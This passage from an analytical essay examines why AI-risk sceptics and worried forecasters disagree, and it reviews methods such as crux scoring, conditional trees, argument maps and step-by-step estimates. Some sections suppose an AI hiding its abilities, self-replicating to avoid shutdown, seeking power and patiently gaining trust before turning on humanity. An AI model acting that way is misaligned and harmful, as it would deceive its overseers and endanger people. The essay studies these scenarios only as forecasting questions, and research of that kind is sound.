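That reading is only partly right, because the question changed in two ways: it counted milder disasters and allowed more time. The worried group's odds of existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 208 times the sceptics'. When milder disasters by 2100 were included, the ratio fell to 6.5, and extending the deadline by 923 years reduced it to about 1.6. In log-odds, roughly 70% of the convergence came from counting milder disasters and 30% from allowing more time. For one of the milder disasters, a large fall in well-being by 2100 caused by people's misuse of AI, the sceptics gave a 4% chance and the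 worried group gave 2%.

A forecast for the year 3023 also deserves very little trust. Rosenberg and colleagues themselves say that nobody has shown they can forecast technology that far ahead. But the answers do show that few of these sceptics thought AI was harmless, and one remarked that his side considered a 1% risk high.

### What the forecasters believed about intelligence

Both groups expected machines to become intelligent, and the sceptics put the probability of powerful AI at 90%. The groups differed more about how complete that intelligence would be and how much power it would bring.

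Sceptics expected a "long tail" of important tasks to still need people even after AI had surpassed humans at 95% of cognitive work. They compared this to self-driving cars, which handled ordinary roads long before they could handle everything. They also expected robots to lag behind software. These expectations are close to the many-skills view, and they explain how someone can expect powerful AI this century and still think humans will remain dominant for centuries more. The worried group thought developers might reach human-level AI just by combining and extending existing methods, and that such an AI would then speed up its own improvement. They held something like the single-capacity view and also believed that returns to intelligence are high.

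Progress since 2023 has weakened the sceptics' case on this point. One sceptic wrote during the project that recent improvements seemed limited to particular domains, and two said in later interviews that they expected limited gains from training on text. Models have since improved across many subjects at once. But the sceptics' claims about robots and the last few per cent of tasks remain largely untested.

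Participants also argued about whether intelligence could overcome the physical difficulty of killing everyone. One sceptic pointed to Iqaluit, a Canadian city of fewer than 10,000 people that can be reached only by air or sea. Another noted that about three quarters of the people in Papua New Guinea live by subsistence farming, so more than seven million people might survive there even if everyone else died. Worried participants replied that an AI could wait to attack, spending years making itself popular and useful until few people lived out of its reach.

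Measured in log-odds, the difficulty of killing the last remote survivors accounts for a little over a quarter of the disagreement. When the question was instead whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the worried group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, so the worried group's odds were still about 47 times higher.

Much of the rest concerned what an AI would want. Sceptics thought an AI could have a vast range of goals, few of which would require human extinction. One put the chance that a sentient AI would seek extinction at 15%, and thought other sceptics would consider even that high. Blake observed that people kill cockroaches in their kitchens but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Worried participants answered that an AI could cause extinction without seeking it, because almost any large project could use the land and energy that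 people depend on. Blake's comparison unintentionally supports this argument, since humans have wiped out many species without trying to.

Field's two camps, which see AI as a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent, also seem to divide over how much power intelligence gives an AI. His safety researchers were only slightly more inclined than other experts to think that advanced AI would develop a drive for self-preservation, averaging 3.7 on a five-point scale, while academics averaged 3.4. They disagreed more about whether people would stay in control, which depends on how much power the AI has. When asked whether people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, the safety researchers averaged 1.3 and the academics 2.9.

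Safety researchers also agreed more strongly than academics that existing kinds of machine learning could produce AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Safety researchers averaged 3.6 on this question and academics 2.4, and only 27% of all respondents agreed. These averages could easily be inaccurate, because the survey included about ten safety researchers and had a response rate of roughly 10%. Field identified the two camps from correlations between answers, some as low as 0.25, so many experts must hold a mixture of the two views.

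### What they believed about markets and society's response

None of these studies measured how well people think markets predict danger, so the evidence about market beliefs is indirect. The most useful evidence comes from forecasts of whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median probability was 43% in the worried group and 2% among the sceptics. The highest forecast from a sceptic, 11.2%, was below the lowest from the worried group, 15%.

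This gap is wide, even allowing for the earlier deadline, given that the two groups agreed almost perfectly about powerful AI. Sceptics expected the economy to absorb AI slowly. They gave a median chance of about 20% that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, because of its cost or a collective decision. The worried group's median was 4%. Some worried participants found the sceptics' view persuasive, and one called the delay in fitting AI into the economy the sceptics' most helpful point.

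Both groups were split on what 15% economic growth would mean for safety. Ten participants said it would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would do neither. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI well enough to profit from it, while others thought it would be a sign that dangerous AI was close. A person's forecast of an AI boom therefore reveals little about their p(doom) unless they also say what they would conclude from one.

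Beliefs about competition came up mostly among the worried participants. One argued that AI risk is an externality, because a company keeps the rewards of its gamble while everyone shares the risk. Another called the leading laboratories reckless. The sceptics relied on people in general, more than on markets, to correct danger. They expected testers, hackers and governments to find the faults in any important system, and regulators to clamp down after the first accidents, as they had with self-driving cars. Worried participants replied that regulation usually comes years after the first problems, and that decades of effort had produced a poor response to climate change and an inadequate one to nuclear weapons.

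One sceptic said his estimate was low partly because safety researchers' estimates were high, since their alarm made a serious response more likely. Their estimates might in turn be high partly because people like him were relaxed. If so, the two groups' estimates aren't independent, and persuading everyone to relax would make the sceptic's forecast less reliable.

None of these studies compares economists with AI researchers, so they can't show whether, as one might expect, economists share the sceptics' beliefs about slow adoption and AI researchers share the worried group's beliefs about rapid growth. The sceptics were mainly generalist forecasters, and Field's respondents all came from machine learning or AI safety. His academics were less worried than his safety researchers, so knowing how AI works isn't enough to make someone worried. A comparison would have to ask both professions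 the same questions about capability, adoption and growth separately. Otherwise an economist who doubts that AI will become powerful would look the same as one who thinks it will be powerful but slow to spread.

### Different starting points

The fourth explanation, a difference in worldview, is the hardest to test, but the participants' conversations make it plausible. In one call, a worried participant whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Wesley asked Blake to imagine that aliens far cleverer than humans arrived on Earth and wanted a different atmosphere. Wesley asked whether he would still base his forecast on how long humanity had survived so far. Blake accepted that AI might become that capable and doubted that anyone would invent adequate safeguards in time, yet he kept his estimate at a fraction of one per cent. Wesley couldn't see how that estimate was consistent with Blake's other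 views.

The moderator suggested that Blake was assigning most of his probability to outcomes nobody had thought of. Wesley replied, "Why does the complexity save you?" He saw no reason why nearly all the unforeseen outcomes should leave people alive, and added that a random rearrangement of the universe's atoms would almost never include humans. He had a point, because ignorance alone doesn't favour survival. But a random arrangement of atoms is a strange baseline, because the future starts from a world with eight billion people, most of whom will try hard to stay alive.

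Another worried participant said that sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while worried people list the things that must go right for it to survive and multiply those. If each list has four items and every item has a 50% chance, the first method gives about a 6% chance of extinction and the second about 94%, although both people are equally unsure about every item. It is a mistake to treat either list as complete, since there can be several routes to catastrophe and several to survival.

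Each side also trusted its own kind of expert. The sceptics' most informative crux was whether superforecasters would become more worried. One of the most informative for the worried group was whether well-known alignment researchers would halve their estimates, but the median sceptic considered this uninformative. It was the most divisive question due to resolve by 2030, and Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to widen the gap by about 10% for the median pair. The participants probably assumed that if people they respected changed their minds, there would be a good reason for it, so the same announcement can be strong evidence to one group and tell the other almost nothing.

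Beliefs about how fragile the world is may affect forecasts of other risks besides AI. In the 2022 tournament, people who thought one kind of disaster was likely tended to think others were too, and the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases as well. A general belief that institutions cope badly would produce this pattern, but so would selection, because people who think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it.

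Selection also limits the eight-week study. The organisers chose 22 people because they disagreed, so we can't infer from the size of the gap how divided experts are in general. The two groups also differed in profession, social circle and perhaps personality, since the sceptics answered emails more readily and met more deadlines. With eleven people on each side, we can't tell whether a belief about intelligence caused someone's low estimate or merely came with being a superforecaster. Rosenberg and colleagues found the worldview differences by reading what people wrote, and never measured them separately.

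### Facts, causes and values

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) points to a similar conclusion from a much larger body of material. The researchers used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. They sorted each claim by type, then compared optimists' arguments with pessimists' to see which claims conflicted. The table covers root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. If all types of claim were equally divisive, each type's share of the disagreements would match its share of the claims.

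| Type of claim | Existential risk: share of claims | Existential risk: share of disagreements | Jobs: share of claims | Jobs: share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 29% | 40% | 29% | 38% |
| What will happen | 11% | 26% | 19% | 48% |
| What is true now | 39% | 19% | 34% | 8% |
| What is good or bad | 17% | 11% | 16% | 7% |

Two thirds of the disagreement about existential risk concerned causes and forecasts, as one would expect if background beliefs were responsible. People who share the same facts still need a general assumption to predict anything from them.

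The disagreement between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers catastrophe nearly certain, is typical. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AIs could recover from the failure of a bad one. They also disagree about whether people's long record of finding countermeasures to new technology applies to a danger that allows no second chance. Competition and the pace of takeoff matter to all three questions. Across all the guests, optimists tended to see AI as something engineers design, which therefore lacks the drives that evolution gave animals, while pessimists tended to see it as developing abilities and goals that nobody intended.

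The debate about jobs comes closest to a debate about markets. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expected AI to eliminate jobs, but they differed over whether the economy would adjust by itself and whether the gains would spread or end up with a few people. Optimists generally pointed to earlier technologies that created more jobs than they destroyed, while some pessimists thought this pattern would break once machines could think. Someone who trusts markets to find new work for displaced people might also trust them to correct dangerous products, but Koçak and colleagues didn't test whether the same speakers held both beliefs.

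The study gives little support to the sceptics' complaint that the case for doom needs unusually long chains of reasoning. Across all topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true and all had to be true, the pessimistic argument would hold 54% of the time and the optimistic one 56%.

One host chose all these guests, and many of them work in technology. The reasons they gave on the podcast may also differ from the ones that convinced them. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, which suggests the extraction was reliable but doesn't test the later step of deciding which claims conflict. The categories are also less distinct than the table suggests. Koçak and colleagues count LeCun's claim that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs as a fact,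 but it works as a background belief about how the world corrects danger. Such beliefs could therefore account for more of the disagreement than the first two rows imply.

Koçak and colleagues cite the eight-week study as independent support for their finding that values matter little. This support is weaker than it looks, because Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for probabilities, and people can agree on a probability but care about it to very different degrees. Still, the two sides' values seem close. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

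## Methods for bringing background beliefs into the open

If the two sides value much the same things, most of their disagreement must come from the beliefs behind their probabilities. Asking people directly for those beliefs doesn't work very well, because people rarely recognise their general assumptions about intelligence or markets as assumptions. Researchers have therefore developed less direct methods, which mostly involve asking people what would change their minds or breaking their arguments into parts.

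### Scoring a crux by how far it would move someone

To find good cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues asked each participant for three probabilities. P(U) is the chance of the ultimate event, here an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. P(C) is the chance of a nearer event, usually by 2030, and P(U|C) is the chance of catastrophe if that event happens. They could then calculate the chance of catastrophe if the nearer event doesn't happen, because the two conditional probabilities, weighted by the chance of each case, must average to P(U).

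In one example, a worried participant starts with an estimate of 25% and gives her crux a 20% chance of occurring. If it occurs, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%. These average to 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), so her numbers are consistent. She should expect her estimate to move up or down by about 7.5 points on average (0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7).

The matching sceptic starts at 1%. His crux also has a 20% chance of occurring, and he moves to 3.37% if it does and 0.41% if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 1%, but he should expect to move only 0.95 percentage points. His crux is only an eighth as informative as hers when measured in percentage points, but nearly twice as informative in log-odds, because his odds will either more than triple or fall by more than half.

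Rosenberg and colleagues measure such movements with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a person who moves from p to q, it is

K = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever actually happened. K is how much a person who now believes q expects to gain in log score by having moved there from p. The value of information (VOI) of a crux is the average of K over its two possible answers:

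VOI = P(C) × K(if C happens) + P(not C) × K(if C doesn't happen)

They also divide each value of information (VOI) by its maximum possible value, the VOI of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The table uses base-10 logarithms.

| | Worried participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 25% | 1% |
| If the crux occurs (20% chance) | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| If it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
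| Expected movement in percentage points | 7.5 | 0.95 |
| Expected movement in log-odds | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| VOI as a share of its maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

The choice of scale decides whose crux looks better. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure, K, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But K on its own is almost nine times as large for the second change. It gives the ranking they wanted only when divided by its maximum, so the divided figure is better for comparing a sceptic's cruxes with a worried person's.

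The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the study's published data and code, includes a simple example of a useless crux. A sceptic called Eve gave a 15% chance that AI would play a large part in damaging cyberattacks, but she put the chance of catastrophe at 3% whether or not it did, so the question had a value of information (VOI) of zero for her.

A question can also score zero because it is poorly worded. Both groups thought instrumental convergence was important, but a question about whether researchers would publish four demonstrations of it scored zero for the median person in each group. One worried participant thought such demonstrations were easy to produce, and another complained that everything depended on who judged them.

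The probabilities people give for the formula can be inconsistent. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 1% says that a crux has a 20% chance of happening and would raise their estimate to 10%. Their estimate if it doesn't happen would then have to be −1.25%, which is impossible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *voivod*, a software package for calculating these scores, accepts either three probabilities or all four. Asking for all four takes longer, but it lets an interviewer find and discuss such mistakes.

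People may also understand "if this happens" differently. A new law on AI might reduce the risk, but its passage would also suggest that something had frightened the government. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants took both effects into account, so a higher risk estimate if the law passed wouldn't mean they thought the law was harmful.

Quick answers are also unreliable. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. They answered some questions in both forms, including one on whether evaluators would find that AI could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe if evaluators did find this was 0.25% in the quick version and 1% in the long one. With only eleven people in each group, chance also affects how the questions rank. When the researchers drew many groups of eleven from the participants,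 the worried group's best question stayed near the top nearly every time, but the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely noise.

VOI also gives low scores to rare events that would be very alarming, because it weights each shift in belief by its probability. Rosenberg and colleagues list these events separately as "red flags". That list is more useful than VOI to someone who wants to know what to watch for, rather than what will probably change their mind.

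A crux score shows which evidence matters to someone, but researchers still have to infer the background belief. The sceptics' second-best question was whether top forecasters would become 90% confident that a technology able to cause human extinction would exist by 2100. This question had no value for the median worried participant. That makes sense if sceptics think even a very intelligent AI would need a weapon that doesn't exist yet, while worried people assume the AI would find or invent one.

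### Cruxes that narrow or widen a disagreement

The value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer to a question would be expected to reduce the disagreement between two people. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement by adding the divergence of Alice's estimate from Bob's to that of Bob's from Alice's. If their estimates are a and b, the sum simplifies to

D = (a − b) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b)

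which is the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds. The VOD is then

VOD = D now − [w × D(if C happens) + (1 − w) × D(if C doesn't happen)]

Alice and Bob may disagree about how probable C is, so w is a compromise derived from the geometric mean of their odds (the square root of the product of the two).

In an example from the study's appendix, Alice thinks there is a 99% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and a 60% chance of doom whether or not it arrives. Bob gives AGI a 1% chance, and puts doom at 60% if it arrives and 0.4% if it doesn't, or about 1% overall. Their current disagreement is the gap between their probabilities of doom (0.59) times the gap between their base-10 log odds (2.17), which is 1.28. It would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.53 if it didn't. Their odds on AGI are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, so w, the weight given to AGI arriving,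 is 50%. The expected disagreement is therefore about 0.77, and the VOD is 1.28 − 0.77, or about 0.5.

A question is a convergent crux if its VOD is positive and a divergent crux if its VOD is negative. Two people can converge even if both become more worried, or both become less worried, as long as the gap between them shrinks. A convergent crux doesn't guarantee convergence, since Alice and Bob will disagree even more if AGI never arrives.

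The question of whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates of catastrophe was a divergent crux, meaning that learning the answer should, on average, widen the disagreement. Riley, one of the worried participants, put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, and would move to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and to about 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Riley thought there was a 20% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates, and Claire thought there was a 1% chance. Using a compromise between those two probabilities of just under 5%, the gap between Riley's and Claire's estimates should grow from 30 percentage points to about 33.

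The expected gap is still 30 points by Riley's own probabilities, however, because Riley's two possible estimates must average to 30%. The increase comes entirely from giving weight to Claire's view that the researchers won't budge. A negative VOD can therefore mean that one person expects the other to be disappointed, rather than that they would interpret the same news in opposite ways.

As a check, Rosenberg and colleagues combined one group's probability of an event with the other group's reactions to it. The question about AI replicating itself ranked eighth among the sceptics' cruxes when calculated with their own probabilities. With the worried group's probabilities, it ranked second and its median value of information (VOI) was about 120 times as high. Such a difference suggests a good question to bet on, since each side thinks the other will be surprised.

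### Conditional trees

A list of separate cruxes doesn't show how they affect one another. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tries to show this by arranging events in branches, where each question may assume particular answers to earlier ones.

A hypothetical tree shows how the estimates combine. A forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will do most of a leading company's research by 2030. If it does, she gives a 40% chance that evaluators will later catch such an AI hiding an ability. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% if they catch one and 8% if they don't. If people still do most of the research in 2030, she puts the risk at 3%. Her overall estimate is 0.5 × (0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 8%) + 0.5 × 3%, or 8.9%. The tree also suggests that she believes AI research is the activity where greater ability brings the most danger.

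McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person how likely AI was to reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would significantly change this estimate, in some cases assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters supplied the probabilities needed to calculate the value of information (VOI).

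To test whether the interviews were useful, McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the interview questions with ten popular ones from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, reached 6.3% of the maximum value of information, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

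The popular questions were a weak comparison, because nobody had chosen them for what they might reveal about extinction. The group of eight forecasters was also very small, and they answered difficult conditional questions quickly. But the interviews did find subjects that the websites had neglected. Questions about harm caused by AI made up 20% of the experts' set and 7% of the websites'. One was whether AI systems would start shutting people out of ordinary life, for example by preventing 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

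The main practical problem is the labour involved. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that yield one or two questions each, with language models or paid crowds doing some of the work. Another drawback is that the 10% rule excludes events that people consider very improbable, and a confident sceptic may put everything alarming in that category.

### Argument maps

An argument map connects claims instead of dated events, so it can include a background belief that no event will settle. In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a widely used example, *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*. Their diagram links disputed questions, such as whether AI will improve in a sudden jump and whether existing machine learning methods can scale up to AGI, to the scenarios and research programmes that depend on the answers. Two people can go through it together and mark where their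 answers first differ.

Cottier and Shah's diagram leaves out some premises that seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, including the claim that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. This kept the diagram readable, but a sceptic from outside the field may reject those premises. A diagram made within one community therefore explains disagreements inside that community better than disagreements with outsiders.

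The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR), which published a summary report in 2022, turned the diagram into a software model that can hold probabilities. The model starts with analogies and general prior beliefs about intelligence, then traces how they affect expectations about the pace of progress and loss of control. A user can change an early belief, such as how hard it is to improve intelligence beyond the human level, and see how much the final risk estimate changes.

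Turning a diagram of claims into numbers requires many probability estimates. If a claim depends on five others, each true or false, a complete model needs the claim's probability under each of the 32 combinations. Nobody has a considered opinion about that many cases, so modellers simplify the connections, and their simplifications become hidden assumptions too.

### Step-by-step estimates and the bias towards low answers

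One relatively easy method is to list the steps on a single path to catastrophe and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at Open Philanthropy. It estimates the probability of catastrophe by 2070.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
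| Building AI that can plan and act with advanced abilities becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

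Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 5%. Each step helps expose a particular belief. A reader who thinks that greater intelligence brings enormous power might raise the fifth probability from 40% to 80%, which would double the total. A reader who trusts customers and courts to punish unsafe products would probably lower the third or fourth.

Yudkowsky objects that multiplying the probabilities of successive steps tends to give answers that are too low, and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. When people estimate later steps, they often don't fully take into account that the earlier ones have happened, and they are reluctant to give any step a probability of 95% or more. They also forget routes that skip a step. His example is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination because he had to survive six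 stages at roughly 50% each. Trump won the nomination, and the forecast had missed that a candidate who has survived five stages is much stronger than he looked at the start.

Small errors compound when the probabilities of several steps are multiplied. If a person should give each of six steps 90% but cautiously says 80%, the product falls from 53% to 26%. Rosenberg and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which a series of questions from Carlsmith led one sceptic to an answer about 100 times smaller than the sceptic's direct estimate of 0.2%. The sceptic then lowered the direct estimate only to 0.1%, and explained that they had been "hedging up" because the date was so far away and they disliked forecasting zero.

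The conflict between the two estimates doesn't show which was wrong. The steps may have made the sceptic too confident, or the sceptic may have given a small number as the direct answer mostly because it felt polite. Defenders of step-by-step estimates usually argue that such conflicts are useful because a person who sees both numbers has to explain the difference. The person can also allow for other routes to catastrophe and work through the steps that survival would require.

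Combining several people's answers can also bias the estimate upward if researchers average each step before multiplying. Suppose one person assigns two steps probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another assigns them 10% and 90%. Each person's answers imply a 9% chance of the full path, but averaging first gives 50% for each step and 25% for the path. Researchers should multiply each person's probabilities first, then average the results.

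### Extracting premises from what people have said

The methods described so far need people willing to answer questions, and most influential people have never filled in a conditional forecast. Koçak and colleagues worked from podcast transcripts instead. Language models first summarised what each guest said about AI. Two models then independently listed the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third compared both lists with the summary and decided the final version. Ordinary software checked that the parts of the output fitted together and sent faulty output back for repair.

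The models sorted premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, value judgements and definitions. They also recorded whether premises worked together, whether one led to another, and whether one was a judgement about another. This makes it possible to see which parts of an argument would fail if a particular premise were false.

About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Guests nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but left a third of their causal claims and over 40% of their value judgements unstated. The models filled these gaps by inferring what else each argument needed, on the assumption that the speaker meant it to be coherent.

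Supplying an argument's missing premises can reveal the priors behind it. The investor Marc Andreessen said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and concluded that fears of AI destroying humanity are unfounded speculation. The models added the missing premise that claims of AI destroying humanity are extraordinary, which is a low prior expressed in words. Someone who thinks a more intelligent species usually displaces a less intelligent one would find the claim rather ordinary, and could accept Andreessen's rule about proof without accepting his conclusion.

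The assumption of coherence is also the method's weak point, because it makes muddled speakers look more logical than they are. Somebody may call a claim extraordinary because it sounds like a film, without having estimated how likely it is. The method also doesn't recover probabilities, so a premise the speaker firmly believes looks the same as a passing remark. And it has no separate category for disagreements about what counts as good evidence. Koçak and colleagues classify these as disagreements about values, which they acknowledge is a limitation.

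Two doctoral students checked the output by working through 30 of the summaries themselves and then reviewing the models' versions. In November 2025, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments, and the students found that the models had missed some arguments. By June 2026, both fully accepted nearly all the arguments, and neither found anything invented.

This improvement is encouraging, but the second check used the same 30 summaries as the first. The researchers had also repeatedly rewritten their instructions to suit these models and this podcast, so the system might do worse on new material. The students judged the arguments against summaries written by language models, so they could easily have missed anything the summaries left out. It is probably safest to show such a list to the speaker and ask which premises they would defend.

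### Questions borrowed from expert elicitation

Researchers who collect expert judgements for engineering or public health face similar problems, and some of their questions work well for AI risk. The researchers usually have experts answer privately before any discussion, so that the first confident speaker doesn't influence everyone else.

It is useful to ask people for their reference class, the set of past cases on which they base an estimate, because others can then check those cases. A worried participant in Rosenberg and colleagues' study had relied on how often other human species died out after *Homo sapiens* arrived. When they learned that the record was less bleak than they had expected, they lowered their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5%.

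People can choose a reference class to suit an answer they already have, so the interviewer should also ask for one that points the other way. Suppose a sceptic thinks that the history of new technologies implies a 0.1% risk, and that the history of more intelligent species implies 30%. If he gives the second comparison a tenth of the weight, his estimate is 3.1%. To keep his estimate at 0.2%, he has to give it about a third of one per cent. He may have good reasons for giving it so little weight, but he should now be able to state them. Wesley, a worried participant, similarly said that conflicting reference classes should "cast doubt on extremely confident starting points".

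Another technique is to ask what imaginary data would change someone's mind, and to work backwards to what they believe now. I. J. Good, the statistician who described the intelligence explosion, called this the device of imaginary results. Suppose a forecaster says that a certain laboratory finding would raise her probability of catastrophe to 50%, and that the finding is 20 times more probable if the world is heading for catastrophe than if it is not. Her current odds of catastrophe must then be 1 to 20, or a probability of about 4.8%. If she had given her current estimate as 1%, at least one of her three answers must change.

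A question about imaginary data led one of the most confident sceptics to raise their estimate of catastrophic risk from AI, which started at 0.000001%. The sceptic saw roughly an even chance that they would change this estimate within seven years, almost certainly upwards. They raised it because a current estimate should already take expected changes into account. They later lowered it without giving a reason, but their final estimate was still 100 times the original. Imaginary data is limited as a method because a real event may include details that nobody imagined.

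Adversarial collaborations also have each side state the other's case. A neutral umpire checks that the description isn't a caricature, and the two sides then agree in advance on what data would change each side's view. Blake, one of the sceptics, wrote that worried people find his side "too anchored on irrelevancies like base rates". This summarises the objection fairly and points to a background belief on which the two groups differ, about how far the past is a guide to AI.

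The person whose view a summary describes is the best judge of its accuracy. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded from a final survey that the groups understood each other, but they never directly asked participants whether the other side had understood them. Some participants said, unprompted, that it hadn't. A simple improvement would be to let participants correct their opponent's summary until they accept it as a statement of their own view.

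### A questionnaire on two beliefs

The following questions combine several of these methods to examine one belief about intelligence (whether abilities arrive together) and one about markets (whether companies correct dangers without being forced to). "Catastrophe" means that AI causes human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100.

1. What is the chance of catastrophe?
2. Consider long-range planning, persuasion, hacking, biology and hiding one's intentions. Once an AI matches top human professionals at one of these, what is the chance that it or its successor matches them at the other four within two years?
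3. Which past case is that answer based on, and which case points the other way?
4. What would your chance of catastrophe be if you knew that the other four abilities would follow within two years? What if you knew that they wouldn't?
5. Suppose an AI product killed 50 people. What is the chance that within a year, without a new law, every leading company would adopt a costly safeguard against similar accidents?
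6. Which past case is that answer based on, and which case points the other way?
7. What would your chance of catastrophe be if you knew that companies would respond in this way? What if you knew that they wouldn't?
8. How would a well-informed person who disagrees with you answer questions 2 and 5, and why?

Question 7 is about how companies would behave, and respondents don't have to assume that the accident has happened. If they did, the accident itself would be evidence about AI, and the two answers wouldn't have to average to the answer to question 1.

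Here are the answers of two invented respondents, Petra and Luis.

| | Petra | Luis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 12% | 2% |
| Other four abilities follow within two years | 75% | 20% |
| Catastrophe if they follow / if they don't | 15% / 3% | 6% / 1% |
| Companies adopt the safeguard | 20% | 60% |
| Catastrophe if they would / if they wouldn't | 4% / 14% | 1% / 3.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe with the other person's answer to question 2 | 5.4% | 4.8% |
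| Chance of catastrophe with the other person's answer to question 5 | 8% | 3% |

All the conditional answers average correctly. If Petra accepted Luis's view of how abilities arrive and kept her other answers, her estimate would fall from 12% to 5.4%, closing almost half the gap in log-odds. Accepting his view of companies would close about a quarter. The two effects may overlap, because a person who expects abilities to arrive together may also expect the first serious accident to come too late for companies to learn from it.

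Even when Petra and Luis both suppose that abilities arrive together, Petra puts the probability of catastrophe at 15% and Luis puts it at 6%. The difference must come from some other belief, perhaps about what such an AI would want or how much power its abilities would give it, so an interviewer should ask about those next.

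## Methods for discounting priors when weighing evidence

After an interviewer has found the beliefs behind Petra's 12% and Luis's 2%, a third person still has to decide how much either forecast should change her own estimate. Each forecast combines what the forecaster has learned with the forecaster's prior, and she wants to use what they have learned without adopting their priors.

### Dividing out the prior

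A reader can ask each expert for two estimates, one from before a piece of evidence and one from after, and keep only the ratio of the later odds to the earlier odds. By Bayes' rule, that ratio is the expert's likelihood ratio for the evidence. Suppose an expert's estimate of the probability of catastrophe rises from 2% to 10% after a month of testing models inside a laboratory. The odds rise from 1/49 to 1/9, a factor of 5.4. A reader who started at 0.5% can apply the same factor and reach 2.7% without judging whether the expert's initial 2% was reasonable.

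Dietrich (2010), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, proved that a group can discount its members' priors and combine their evidence, even if nobody describes that evidence. The group starts from its own prior and multiplies it by the ratio of each member's belief after seeing their evidence to their belief before. The result is what the group would believe if everyone had shared all their evidence. The proof assumes that the members' evidence is independent and that the group accepts each member's reading of their own evidence.

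Rosenberg and colleagues recorded estimates at the start and end of the eight-week study, so we can divide out the priors. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, which multiplies the odds by 0.75, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which multiplies the odds by 1.2. If we treat each median as one person's estimate, two months of reading and argument provided almost no evidence either way.

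The final medians still differ by a factor of about 208 in odds, so evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 208 to move the median sceptic to the worried group's median, or about 1/208 to move the median worried participant the other way.

People rarely remember their starting points. An expert who has followed AI for twenty years has to reconstruct what she believed beforehand, and hindsight will probably pull that towards what she thinks now, which makes her evidence look weaker than it was. Dietrich's priors rest only on information that everybody shares, which suggests it is better to ask what the expert would say if she knew only what a well-informed outsider knows. Readers should also leave out any evidence they have already counted. The worried participant who cut his estimate from 60% to 30% was reacting to public news, so a reader who has already adjusted for the same news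 shouldn't apply his ratio as well.

### When experts read the evidence differently

Forensic scientists have argued about nearly the same method, in which an expert witness reports a likelihood ratio for a fingerprint and each juror multiplies their own prior odds by it. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, object that Bayesian reasoning doesn't support using the expert's ratio this way. They argue that a likelihood ratio is "subjective and personal", so each juror needs to use their own.

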